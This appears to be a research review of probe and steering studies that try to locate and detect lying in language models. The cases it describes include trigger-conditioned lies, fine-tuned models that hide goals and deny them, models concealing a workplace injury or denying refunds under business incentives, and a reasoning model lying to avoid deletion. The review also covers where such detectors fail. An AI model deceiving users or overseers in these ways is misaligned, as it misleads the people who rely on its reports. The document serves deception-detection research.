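| Run | Trigger in prompt | Answer | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger model, honest | no | right | 0.076 | 0.082 |
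| Trigger model, lying | yes | wrong | 0.165 | 0.178 |
| Wrong-answer model | no | wrong | 0.077 | 0.078 |

Mistakes have about the same residual rank as honest answers, while the rank for lies is more than twice as high. Wrong answers alone therefore don't raise residual rank in these models. But only the lies had a trigger in the prompt, so the trigger itself may explain their higher rank.

A few extra tokens can raise residual rank substantially. "Q: What is the capital of France? A:" is about 11 tokens, which leaves three singular values after the first eight. Suppose these three are equal and together make up 0.077 of the total. If a three-token trigger added three more of the same size, residual rank would rise from 0.077 to 0.143, most of the way to 0.165, whether the answer was true or false.

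Two more runs would test this explanation. One would give the wrong-answer model the trigger too, and the other would train another copy to answer correctly with and without it. If residual rank also rose in both runs, the trigger would explain the result.

The wrong-answer model also has different weights from the trigger model and learned a simpler task. Some of the difference between them could come from the trigger model storing two answers to each question and a rule for choosing between them.

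The trigger model may not be lying, either. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, point out that a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It may instead have come to believe the claim, or produce it as a reflex. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Nyoma's trigger model answers correctly without the trigger, so it has access to the truth in that context, but its triggered answer could still be a reflex. The wrong-answer model began as an ordinary GPT-2 and may have kept whatever it knew about capitals.

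### Lies and mistakes in chat models

Nyoma also tested three chat models without fine-tuning, which removes the problem of different weights. The lying prompt set up a story in which the true answer was wrong and told the model to stay in character. Nyoma kept only the facts that a model got right when asked plainly and wrong in the story. For comparison, the table includes hallucinations, which are false answers to questions whose answers the model doesn't know.

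| Model | Facts | Honest | Lie | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18 | 0.160 | 0.227 | 0.208 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40 | 0.198 | 0.279 | 0.227 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 34 | 0.117 | 0.300 | 0.198 |

The lie had the higher residual rank for every fact in every model. Even with 18 facts, this would happen by chance only about once in 262,000 attempts. The main weakness is that every lie used the same role-play template, which matters more than the small samples. The 40 facts in the largest model therefore amount to one comparison between two kinds of prompt, repeated 40 times.

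Hallucinations also raise residual rank, by 36% and 44% of the gap between honest answers and lies in the two larger models. In the smallest model, a separate comparison on unmatched questions gave 0.208 for hallucinations and 0.176 for honest answers, and Nyoma concludes that residual rank there partly tracks uncertainty. Consistent with this, *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a related measure of rank, computed across several replies and layers, to estimate a model's uncertainty.

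Comparing a lie with an honest answer about the same fact keeps the difficulty of the question the same. Nyoma argues that this removes the problem, but a model can give the true answer a high probability when honest and still split its probability among several false answers when lying, as Llama did with Australia's capital. This is less of a concern for the role-play lies, because Nyoma's prompts supplied the false answer.

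A better comparison would use the same role-play prompt to ask about facts the model doesn't know. The prompt would be just as long and the answers would still be false, but the answers wouldn't contradict anything the model knew. If residual rank stayed as high as it is for lies, the prompt would be the cause. If it fell, that would be good evidence that contradicting known facts raises the rank.

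An average over all layers can't show where the conflict arises. In GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, the average rise of 0.089 could mean a rise of 0.089 in every layer, or of 0.356 in three layers and none in the other nine. Nyoma computes the measure layer by layer before averaging, so plotting it against depth would take no new experiment.

### Matching the length of the prompts

The role-play instructions make the lying prompts longer than the honest ones. In one of Nyoma's tests, honest prompts averaged 43 tokens and lying prompts 73. To control for this, Nyoma took 20 geographical facts and padded the honest prompts for Qwen2.5-1.5B with repeated "Note:" tokens until the lengths matched. The score for honest answers rose from 0.160 to 0.179, while the score for lies stayed at 0.238. Every lie still scored higher than the honest answer about the same fact, but the gap shrank by about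 a quarter.

Repeated tokens are a weak control for prompt length. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) varied the prompts given to a small model, Pythia-410M, and used the entropy of the squared singular values to measure how widely each prompt's activations spread. Longer prompts increased the spread, but repeating tokens sharply reduced it in the middle layers.

For example, suppose a prompt has 16 tokens whose activations are all the same length and at right angles to one another. The first eight directions capture half the total, so residual rank is 0.5. Adding 16 more tokens of the same kind raises it to 0.75. Adding 16 identical copies of a single new token instead lowers it to 0.45, because the copies all lie along one direction. Real copies of "Note:" have different activations because they occupy different positions, but they will still add less variety than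 an instruction of the same length.

Padding can also disturb a model in other ways. Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations of 48 neutral prompts, so that a probe trained on one model could run on others. A probe trained on Qwen separated lies from honest answers in Phi-3 with an AUROC of 0.96. After padding, the AUROC fell to nearly 0, meaning the probe rated the honest answer as more deceptive than the lie in almost every pair. Nyoma couldn't tell whether length had driven the original result or Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to the filler.

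A bluffing game gives a better-matched comparison. In one prompt, the model must make the user believe something false to win, and in the other it must help a teammate. The model invents its own lies. Residual rank was higher for all 24 lies in Qwen2.5-7B and all 11 in Phi-3-mini. The prompts are nearly the same length, so length is unlikely to explain these results, but they do differ in whether the model is competing or cooperating. The control game in the brain-scan study held that kind of difference constant.

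### Honest and dishonest twins

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned two versions of each of five models. The "honest" twin learned correct answers to questions from the TruthfulQA test, and the "dishonest" twin learned plausible wrong answers to the same questions. Each twin is the original model plus an adapter, a small set of extra weights that training adjusts. Zolfaghari averaged the activations over all tokens and trained a probe at each layer to tell the twins apart.

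| Model | Best AUROC for the twins | Layer | Best AUROC without fine-tuning | Two unrelated adapters, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 1 | 0.805 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 2 | 0.838 | 0.999 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.000 | 2 | 0.720–0.746 | 0.992 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 3 | 0.819 | 0.994 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.9997 | 23 | 0.725 | 1.000 |

In four of the five models, the probe separated the twins perfectly by layer 3. Zolfaghari doesn't interpret this as lying. The design doesn't test whether the dishonest twin still knows the right answers, so its replies may be sincere mistakes.

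The probe's scores may not reflect honesty at all. Without fine-tuning, both conditions use the same model, which would produce identical activations for identical text. The probe still scored between 0.72 and 0.84, so the text in the two conditions must have differed. The rest of the separation appeared once fine-tuning had also given the two conditions different weights, and a probe could be detecting which adapter was running.

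The last column shows a direct test of this, in which Zolfaghari trained two more adapters on data unrelated to the difference between honest and dishonest answers. A probe could tell them apart almost perfectly from the first layer. In these models, then, any two fine-tuned versions might produce an AUROC near 1.0 at layer 1.

Such traces appear even when a model processes text unrelated to its fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the activations of 33 fine-tuned models with those of their originals on the first five tokens of random web text. Adding the average difference back into a fine-tuned model's activations as it generates text makes its output resemble the fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking produced recipes in reply to unrelated requests. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning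 data mostly removed the trace.

This also affects how to interpret another of Zolfaghari's results. Probes trained on TruthfulQA kept an AUROC above 0.99 on MMLU exam questions in four of the models. This transfer may not reflect a general signal of honesty, because the same two adapters produced the activations for both datasets, and a probe that distinguished between the adapters would transfer just as well.

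Zolfaghari argues that the adapter signal and the honesty signal are largely separate, because the directions the two probes use have an average cosine below 0.05. This is weak evidence, since any two adapters can differ in arbitrary ways. The direction that separates one pair needn't resemble the direction that separates another, even if neither has anything to do with honesty. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space have an average absolute cosine of about 0.01.

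Comparing two honest twins would be more informative. TruthfulQA lists more than one correct answer to many questions, so one twin could learn the first and the other the second. Both would be honest and trained on the same questions by the same procedure, and only the wording of their answers would differ. If a probe separated them perfectly at layer 1, the original score would not be evidence about honesty. If it scored about 0.6, most of the original separation would have to come from a difference between right and wrong answers. The unrelated adapters can't quite settle this, because their training data may have differed more than the twins' did. The Pythia results suggest that it did, since a probe separated the unrelated adapters perfectly at layer 1 but the honest and dishonest twins only at much later layers.

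Another useful test would be to train the probe on one honest and one dishonest twin, then run it on a new pair trained from different random starting points. If the probe still tells the two apart, it is probably detecting a signal of honesty rather than traces peculiar to the first pair.

Something close to this may have happened by accident. When Zolfaghari reworded the TruthfulQA questions, the probe's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, which Zolfaghari attributes to the probe's dependence on exact phrasing. But the MMLU questions share even less phrasing with the originals, and the probe worked well on those. Zolfaghari had lost the original computing environment and notes that the adapters for the rewording test may have been trained with different settings. If the probe's direction came from the earlier adapters, the probe could have failed because the adapters were new.

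### The same denial, true and false

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training their probes on a separate collection of 163,000 conversations, in which the text itself usually shows whether a reply is false. The labels do not identify any particular fine-tuned model. The researchers then tested eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Seven came from Cooney and colleagues, who had checked that the models mention the goal in their written reasoning.

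When two versions of a model deny having the same goal, one can be lying while the other tells the truth. With the reasoning removed, a probe separated such denials with an AUROC of 0.995. The two versions still have different weights, but a constant shift from fine-tuning should largely cancel out because the probe's score is the difference between its values for two possible replies, "Yes" and "No", to a follow-up question about truthfulness.

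They also kept the weights fixed by asking each version about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight versions, and 0.63 for the worst. Cooney and colleagues had reported much weaker results a few months earlier. The balanced accuracy of their detectors based on activations or word probabilities fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on these trained lies.

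One of the eight versions comes close to comparing a lie with a mistake. It steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaves normally with free users, and it denies having this goal to both groups. The probe's AUROC was 0.997 with enterprise customers but 0.75 with free users, where it flagged only 2% of the false denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts for free users may believe it has no such goal. If so, the same weights produce a lie in one context and a sincere mistake in the other, and the probe separates them. But this suggestion needs evidence of that belief from outside the probe, and Cooney and colleagues note that demonstrating a hidden belief is already a form of lie detection.

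### Control tasks for probes

A probe can also score well because it has learned something the experimenter didn't intend. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

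selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer was 97.3% accurate on parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The second probe was slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but it could have reached that score largely through memorisation.

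A highly selective probe can still track something that merely correlates with the target property, such as obedience instead of truth. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore goes too far when it says that high selectivity indicates that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

The control labels have to track whatever shortcut the experimenter suspects the probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching a given point in a model's reasoning will recover the right answer. Patching succeeds more often at earlier points, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives every example at the same position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among examples at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control,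 by an average of 0.28 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

When a probe appears to detect lying, the usual suspicion is that it is detecting the prompt or the adapter instead. An experimenter could write ten honest and ten lying prompts, label each one red or blue at random, and train a control probe to predict the colour. The control would probably succeed, because a layer's 4,096 activations are more than enough to tell 20 prompts apart. The experimenter would then need to test the probe for lying on prompts that weren't in its training data.

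This control is impossible with only one honest prompt and one lying prompt, because colouring one red and the other blue reproduces the original labels. The same is true of one honest twin and one dishonest twin. Shuffling the labels of individual examples doesn't solve the problem. When Zolfaghari tried this, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, as it should. But shuffling gives each twin a mixture of both labels, so neither dishonesty nor the adapter predicts the label any more.

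Jayabahu gives a formula for how closely the label "deceptive instruction" matches the label "the model lied". With equal numbers of both instructions, they agree at a rate of

½ [ (1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive ]

where each d is how often the model lies under that instruction. If it lies 10% of the time under the honest instruction and 70% under the deceptive one, the labels agree on 80% of runs, and the other 20% can show which one a probe follows. Nyoma kept only facts that the model answered truthfully under one prompt and falsely under the other, so the agreement is 100% and no such runs remain.

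### Perfect scores in the first layers

Hewitt and Liang found that probes on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but with lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4). They suggest that word identity is easier to read near the input, so a probe there can rely more on memorised words. Choosing the layer with the highest accuracy could therefore mean choosing the one where a probe can most easily use a shortcut.

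After one layer, a model has done little of the processing needed to determine whether a statement is true, but the wording of the prompt and the effects of an adapter are already present. In Llama-3.1-8B, the honest and lying truth directions only begin to separate at about layer 9, so a perfect lie-detection score at layer 1 comes too early to depend on a comparison between a known truth and a false answer.

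Nyoma acknowledges that their own probes may have detected a prompt template rather than the lies themselves. Probes trained on role-play lies about geography separated lies from honest answers about science with an AUROC of at least 0.965 at every layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but all the lies began with the same invitation to play a fiction game. When Nyoma trained probes on role-play lies and tested them on the bluffing game, or the reverse, the average AUROC within a model was 0.87. This lower score is better evidence that the two kinds of lie have something in common. But those probes read only one layer, about 65% of the way through the network, so they can't show where what they have in common first appears.

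## Lies told without an instruction to lie

Developers worry less about a model that lies when instructed to than about one that hides a fault because its role gives it a reason to. In Llama-3.1-70B, the two kinds of lie produce partly similar internal activity while the model writes its reply, but before the reply begins, a probe can barely predict an uninstructed lie. No published study appears to have shown that both kinds depend on the same layers.

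### Probes trained on orders and tested on misconduct

In February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, which tests whether a probe trained on instructed lies detects other kinds. According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, they inserted the same factual statement as the model's reply under two prompts, one asking it to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive one. They trained the probe on all but the last five tokens of the statement, so a sentence about the blue whale breaks off before "largest" or "smallest". Because the statement is the same under both prompts, the probe can only learn what the prompt changes.

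They then ran the detector on role-played misconduct, such as a trader who hides insider trading and a model that deliberately fails safety tests, and its AUROC was above 0.96. They also reported catching at least 96% of deceptive replies with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. When Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the detector, they found that the released code set this threshold from the scores of single tokens, although a reply's score is the average over its tokens. With the threshold corrected, the detector caught 73.2% of deceptive replies. The error doesn't affect the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

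The probe also fired on some completely honest replies, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. They may partly detect a shift from recalling facts to making things up. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports an average AUROC of 0.689 for this kind of probe in Gemma 2 9B, across ten sets of deceptive replies. The probe scored 0.984 on a game that openly asks the model to lie, but 0.374 on lies about known facts from the MASK benchmark, which pressures the model to lie without telling it to. Using a prompt pair about dishonesty under pressure raised the MASK score to 0.697, though the researchers picked the pair after seeing the scores.

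None of this shows where in the network deception happens. Across 2,000 probes on Gemma, the choice of layer explained only 2.7% of the variation in scores and the choice of prompts 70.6%, but the researchers tried just three layers, all from about the midpoint onwards. Von Klinski and colleagues' rule was to use the earliest layer where each probe got its best score on held-out training data. In Llama 3.3 70B, this was layer 4 of 80 for the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions, but they used layer 22 because it worked better on role-played deception. Since the probe did its training task as well at layer 4 as at any later layer, it was probably detecting the words of the instruction.

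They also tested a second probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, trained on stories in which a character has a concrete reason to lie or tell the truth. When true and false answers shared a persona prompt, its AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.82, while the instruction-trained probe's fell much further, to 0.44.

### Ordered and tempted lies in one model

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared spontaneous and instructed lies in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one spontaneous scenario, the model compiles safety logs for a factory. According to its prompt, a guard failure injured a worker, and reporting this will bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. A user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. In the instructed scenarios, the prompt contains a fact and an instruction to answer honestly, to fabricate (state something false) or to omit (leave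 out relevant truth).

A second language model judged which spontaneous replies were deceptive. The labels for the instructed replies came from the prompt, regardless of what the model wrote, so a probe could score perfectly on them just by detecting the instruction to lie.

For each setting, Luikham subtracted the average honest activity from the average deceptive activity to get a direction for deception. When activity at layer 35 of 80 was averaged over the reply's tokens, the cosine between the spontaneous and instructed directions was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. At the last prompt token, it was only 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. Noise may account for some of this drop, so the directions could still be related at that token.

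Probe transfer was also uneven. The table gives balanced accuracy at layer 35, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest replies, for which guessing gives 50%:

| Training data | Test data | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed, reply tokens | Instructed, reply tokens | 100% |
| Spontaneous, reply tokens | Instructed, reply tokens | 98.0% |
| Spontaneous, reply tokens | Spontaneous, reply tokens | 93.4% |
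| Instructed, last prompt token | Spontaneous, reply tokens | 89.3% |
| Spontaneous, last prompt token | Spontaneous, last prompt token | 53.0% |

The fourth row is the best result for any instructed probe on spontaneous lies. Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, so a probe that can find them generalises better, or that their noisier labels make the probe less likely to rely on features of one setting. A simpler explanation is that probes trained on instructed lies may mostly detect the order to lie. In a simple model, both kinds of lie share a signal that separates them from honest replies by 3 standard deviations, and the order adds a 5.2 standard deviation signal at right angles to it. The directions separating each kind of lie from honest replies then have a cosine of 0.5. A probe trained on spontaneous lies uses only the shared signal and is 93% accurate on both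 kinds. A probe trained on instructed lies relies mostly on the signal from the order, so it is almost perfect on instructed lies but at most 77% accurate on spontaneous ones, which lack that signal.

A probe trained on instructed replies could label every spontaneous reply honest because there is no instruction to lie. Probes trained this way to identify the type of deception showed roughly this pattern. They recognised 99.5% of honest spontaneous replies but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions.

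Accuracies at other layers give the closest available comparison of depth. Probes trained on spontaneous lies were 82% to 87% accurate on instructed lies at layers 20 and 25, and 97% to 98% accurate from layer 30. The best kind of probe trained on instructed lies was exactly 50% accurate on spontaneous lies at layers 20 and 25, then reached 64% at layer 30 and 87% at layer 35. A single probe therefore seems to start working better on both kinds of lie about 30% to 45% of the way through the network. The heads that Yang and colleagues found most influential for instructed lies in Llama 3.1 8B are at a similar depth. But an accuracy of exactly 50% can mean that every run fell on one side of the threshold, so the probe's direction might already have separated lies from honest answers at layer 20. AUROCs for layers 20 and 25 would show whether it did.

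A detector that works on instructed lies may not work on spontaneous ones. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that, in both models tested, its detector separated instructed deception from truthful replies almost perfectly but barely detected spontaneous deception.

### Steering with a signal that probes can barely read

Luikham also added the directions to the residual stream at layers 19 to 32. The table shows the judge's average deception scores, from 0 to 100, for directions taken at the last prompt token and added at full strength:

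| Runs | Pushed towards | Unsteered | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted to fabricate | Honesty | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Tempted to omit | Honesty | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
| Told to fabricate | Honesty | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Told to omit | Honesty | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |
| Tempted to fabricate | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Tempted to omit | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
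| Told to be honest | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Told to be honest | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

Directions from each setting changed behaviour in the other, and the instructed direction had the larger effect in six of the eight rows. Six random directions of the same strength left spontaneous fabrication between 3.9 and 10.5. Random directions therefore can't explain the large increases, but they nearly explain the fall from 6.2 to 3.6, because the model rarely fabricated to begin with.

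Luikham therefore looked separately at the scenarios in which the unsteered model did fabricate. Steering with the instructed direction made 97% of these replies honest, compared with 86% for the spontaneous direction and an average of 35% for random ones. The first two percentages fit 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios, so the two real directions differ by only three replies. The random directions are also a lenient control, because they barely affected the model's ability to predict ordinary text. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 4.8 without steering and 5.1 to 5.3 with random directions, but 7.3 to 9.1 with the real ones. A stricter test would use a direction for an unrelated trait that disturbed the model as much as the real directions did.

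These directions come from the token where a probe could barely detect a coming spontaneous lie. In one set of runs, the probe's accuracy there stayed between 54% and 58% at every layer from 20 to 40. Yet directions from that token generally steered better than directions from the reply, where probes worked well.

Part of the explanation is that steering pushes every run by the same amount, so it doesn't have to sort runs into lies and honest replies. The probe at the last prompt token had an AUROC of 0.604. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal variance, the averages differ by 0.37 standard deviations, far too little to classify single runs reliably. A push of 4 standard deviations in the direction of that difference would be more than ten times its natural size.

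Directions from the reply also damage the model more, probably because they carry information about particular words. At full strength, they raised perplexity to between 9.4 and 64.5. At half strength, they reduced spontaneous fabrication almost as much as prompt directions did, to scores of 1.1 to 2.3 compared with 1.0 to 1.4. The most damaging direction came from spontaneous omissions. Steering towards honesty with it at full strength left the omission score at 55, slightly above the score without steering. Directions from the prompt token therefore work better partly because they can be applied more strongly before the model breaks down.

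The steering result also doesn't show that the model decides to lie at the last prompt token. Luikham measured the directions there but added them at every token, including those in the reply.

The reply was already determined when the prompt ended, despite the 53% accuracy, because the model always chose its most probable next token. The information must exist somewhere in the prompt's activations, though perhaps at other tokens or in a form that a linear probe can't read. A model can also prepare the word "No" without representing it as a lie.

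Each scenario had a single reply, so the lying and honest runs came from different scenarios. The direction at the last prompt token could therefore reflect how tempting a scenario was, which may depend on details such as the size of the fine. This would be easier to test with pairs of prompts that differ only in the fine, where the model lies in response to one and replies honestly to the other.

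Glover also reports that a probe on the final prompt token performs near chance, with AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.59, but for a different reason. The probe is scored only on ranking deceptive replies against honest replies to the same scenario, and runs sampled from an identical prompt don't differ until the reply begins.

### The same false words in an honest run

The lie is already in the text when a probe reads the reply's tokens. The factory prompt describes a guard failure and the reply denies it, so a probe could reach 93% by detecting the contradiction. Such a probe would work equally well on a false sentence that someone else had written.

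To find out, an experimenter could copy the model's false reply word for word into other runs and apply the same probe. The important case is a run with no threat of fines, in which the model would report the failure if left to answer for itself. With the denial "No guard failure caused an injury", the predictions are:

| Prompt | Probe detects falsehood | Probe detects lying under the incentive | Probe detects the threat | Probe detects the wording |
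|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard failed, fines threatened | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| Guard failed, no fines | Flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Guard worked, fines threatened | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

A model has no separate record of who chose the earlier words in its turn, so after reading an inserted false denial, it may process the rest of the reply as a lie it is telling. The experimenter should therefore compare scores token by token. If the second run looks honest until the first false word and deceptive afterwards, the inserted text is responsible. If the original run already looks deceptive before that word, the cause must be in the prompt or the model's preparation, and the third run would show whether it is just the threat.

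Luikham didn't run this control, and results from other settings are mixed. Hollinsworth and colleagues used matched denials to show that false text can't explain every successful probe. Jayabahu used replies that make no claim to show that a high score can come from the prompt alone. Neither experiment included lies that a model told under an incentive in its prompt.

### More layers to read than to change

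A model might have an internal signal that is active whenever it deceives. Smith and colleagues point out that such a signal could help cause the deception or merely be a by-product of it. Either kind would help a detector, but changing a by-product wouldn't make the model honest.

In a post about research at the company CapSen AI, Glover reports testing three Gemma 3 models and Llama 3.3 70B on 48 scenarios involving sales pressure, an agent's own failure or a finding that threatened the model's continued use. No prompt told the models to lie. Another model graded about 6,900 replies, and Glover subtracted the average internal activity over honest replies from the average over deceptive ones. The resulting direction separated honest from deceptive replies with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97, compared with 0.58 to 0.68 for a probe given only the length of the reply.

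Glover then added the direction while giving the models an extra instruction to keep the problem hidden. The share of honest replies rose from at most 7% to between 77% and 99%, depending on the model. When an instruction to answer honestly was added instead, the share was only 1% to 11%. In one example, the steered model gave the true error rate of 12%. When the direction was added too strongly, the model repeated that it needed to cover something up. A direction taken entirely from spontaneous lies can therefore counteract an order to deceive. Luikham's spontaneous direction also did this, but less completely.

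Deception was readable in 17 to 60 layers, depending on the model, but steering restored honesty in only 3 to 9 layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the layers where steering worked formed two narrow bands around layers 14 and 16.

The residual stream would produce much of this difference between readable and steerable layers anyway, because a signal can stay readable long after the model has used it. The first readable layer is therefore more informative than the number of readable layers, and the steerable layers show where an added vector can still affect the answer. The layers Glover uses as examples are 40% to 50% of the way through the models. Yang, Sun and Buzsáki found that steering against instructed lies also worked only where the truth directions turn, at a similar depth in Llama-2-7b-chat. This is modest evidence that spontaneous and instructed lies are vulnerable to steering at similar depths.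 Patching activations between honest runs and runs with spontaneous lies would test this more directly.

The detector in the post also averages activity over the reply, so the same-text problem applies. Glover finds that the detector's direction is almost identical (cosine of at least 0.98) to one built only from grades of how much each reply concealed. The detector may be responding to sentences that leave out the awkward fact.

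### Inconsistent answers without an incentive

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, looked for deception on prompts that give the model no reason to deceive. The model reads a list of facts such as "Lucy Young can contact Brenda Torres" and must say whether one person can reach another through a chain of contacts. In some lists a link is missing. If the model wrongly says the chain is complete, but then correctly answers a shorter question about the same missing link, they count the inconsistency as deceptive behaviour.

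The researchers plotted activity in Gemma 2 9B along its main directions of variation and coloured the inconsistent runs red. As the chains grew longer, the red points gathered in one cluster at layer 11 of 42, and the researchers concluded that deceptive behaviour appears in relatively early layers. The colours come from the model's later answers and are the same at every layer, so only the clustering is informative. But the clustering could have other causes. For example, a language model had reworded the questions at random, and some wordings may both cluster together and cause more errors. In Llama 3.1 8B, the red points were spread across clusters.

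It is also doubtful that these runs are lies. A model can fail on a long chain and succeed on a short one because the short one is easier. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistency alone can't rule this out, and combine their inconsistency score with a second score for whether a model consistently errs in one direction. But a habit of completing chains would not show that the model knew the right answer when it gave the wrong one.

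### Knowing what a customer is owed

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) checks beforehand whether a model knows the truth. In its benchmark, KnownLieBench, a customer-service model first answers a neutral question about whether a customer is entitled to something, such as a refund. The model then talks to the customer with either a business incentive to deny the entitlement or an explicit instruction to do so.

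Across 18 models, about 24% of the scored conversations contained a lie under the incentive alone and about 69% under the instruction. With a customer who started out distrustful, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9% of conversations under the incentive alone and 88% under the instruction, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 53% and 86%. How often a model lies when told to is therefore a poor guide to how often it lies unprompted. The instructed version also included a deceptive role and worked examples, so the instruction alone may not account for the whole increase.

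The study also examines Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 3.1 8B with the Jacobian lens, a method that translates activity in intermediate layers into scores for words. In 16 short scenarios, the researchers subtracted the score for "no" from the score for "yes" as a measure of whether the customer was entitled. The measure was similar under honest and deceptive prompts at the customer's question, but lower under the deceptive prompt when the model was about to answer.

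These scenarios told the model to deny the entitlement, so they provide no evidence about spontaneous lies. The drop could also be the model preparing to say "no". The benchmark's own conversations would be more useful, because Llama 3.1 8B lied in about half of them under the incentive alone. That would give researchers plenty of honest and lying runs in a model whose layers they have already studied for instructed lies.

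## Reasoning models: where in the text the lie is settled

A reasoning model writes out its thinking, often hundreds of words, before it answers. Each token is processed by every layer, so the model's activity forms a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token. Comparing layers at the last token of the prompt covers only one column. A chat model usually begins its answer right after that token, but a reasoning model may begin its answer 500 tokens later, and the lie could form anywhere in between.

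*Reasoning Theater* (2026) maps probe accuracy by layer and position in the text for exam questions, with no lying involved. On fairly easy questions, probes on about the last two-thirds of the layers of GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model, could predict its final answer early in the text. On harder questions, their accuracy rose gradually through the text. A layer that looks uninformative at one token can therefore become informative 200 tokens later.

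Random sampling is another reason one column isn't enough. Two runs on the same prompt are identical until their sampled tokens differ, so a probe on the prompt can at best estimate how likely a lie is, not determine whether a particular run will contain one.

### A threat in place of an order

*When Thinking LLMs Lie* tested QwQ-32b, a reasoning model with 64 layers. The system prompt states a fact, such as that Nestlé does not have headquarters in Mexico, and the user asks a yes-or-no question about it. The threatening version says the model will be deleted if it leaks the truth, and adds, "If you lie, you will remain operational." The neutral version has no threat. Under the threat, the model lied at least 60% of the time on each of six subjects.

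The researchers recorded activity at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning, and plotted it along its two main directions. Up to layers 43–44, only the two prompts were separate. From there up to layers 51–52, true and false statements were separate too. The truth direction later reverses in chat models told to lie, but it didn't here. True and false statements stayed apart to the end in the neutral runs but moved back together in the threatened runs.

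The researchers suggest that a threat means something different from an order, and that an internal conflict or moral dilemma brings the clusters closer together. But these experiments differ from the chat-model ones in several other ways.

The most obvious explanation is timing. QwQ's next token is the start of its reasoning, usually "Okay" in the printed examples, rather than "Yes" or "No". If the late reversal in chat models comes from a growing answer signal, there is no reason to expect it when the model is not about to answer. In the earlier calculation, setting the answer signal to zero gives a cosine of 1 between the honest and lying truth directions, however strong the truth signal is.

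The threatened runs also mixed lies with truthful replies, which weakens any reversal, as it did in the chat models that only partly obeyed. With the signal strengths used for those models, a model that lied 60% of the time would have a cosine of only −0.2, and its true and false averages would be little more than a third as far apart as in honest runs. A mixture could therefore bring the clusters closer together and leave a reversal too weak to see in a plot. This explanation requires the model to have already begun preparing its answer, so it is an alternative to the timing explanation.

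The apparent truth signal might also come from the prompt's wording. In the printed examples, the prompt contains "not" whenever the statement is false, as with Nestlé and Mexico. A signal that tracked this word would not be expected to reverse under a threat, because the word is the same with or without one.

QwQ also belongs to the Qwen family, and in the chat-model study the truth directions of Qwen-14B diverged without becoming opposed. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by giving QwQ an empty reasoning section, so it has to answer at once. If the reversal then appeared under the threat, timing would be the likely cause. If it appeared only with a direct order to lie, the kind of prompt would matter more.

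The study's detector doesn't help to locate the lie. The researchers measured its reported 89% accuracy by testing whether it could tell threatening prompts from prompts that merely allowed lying. The model never lied under the second kind, so a detector that only recognized threats would do just as well.

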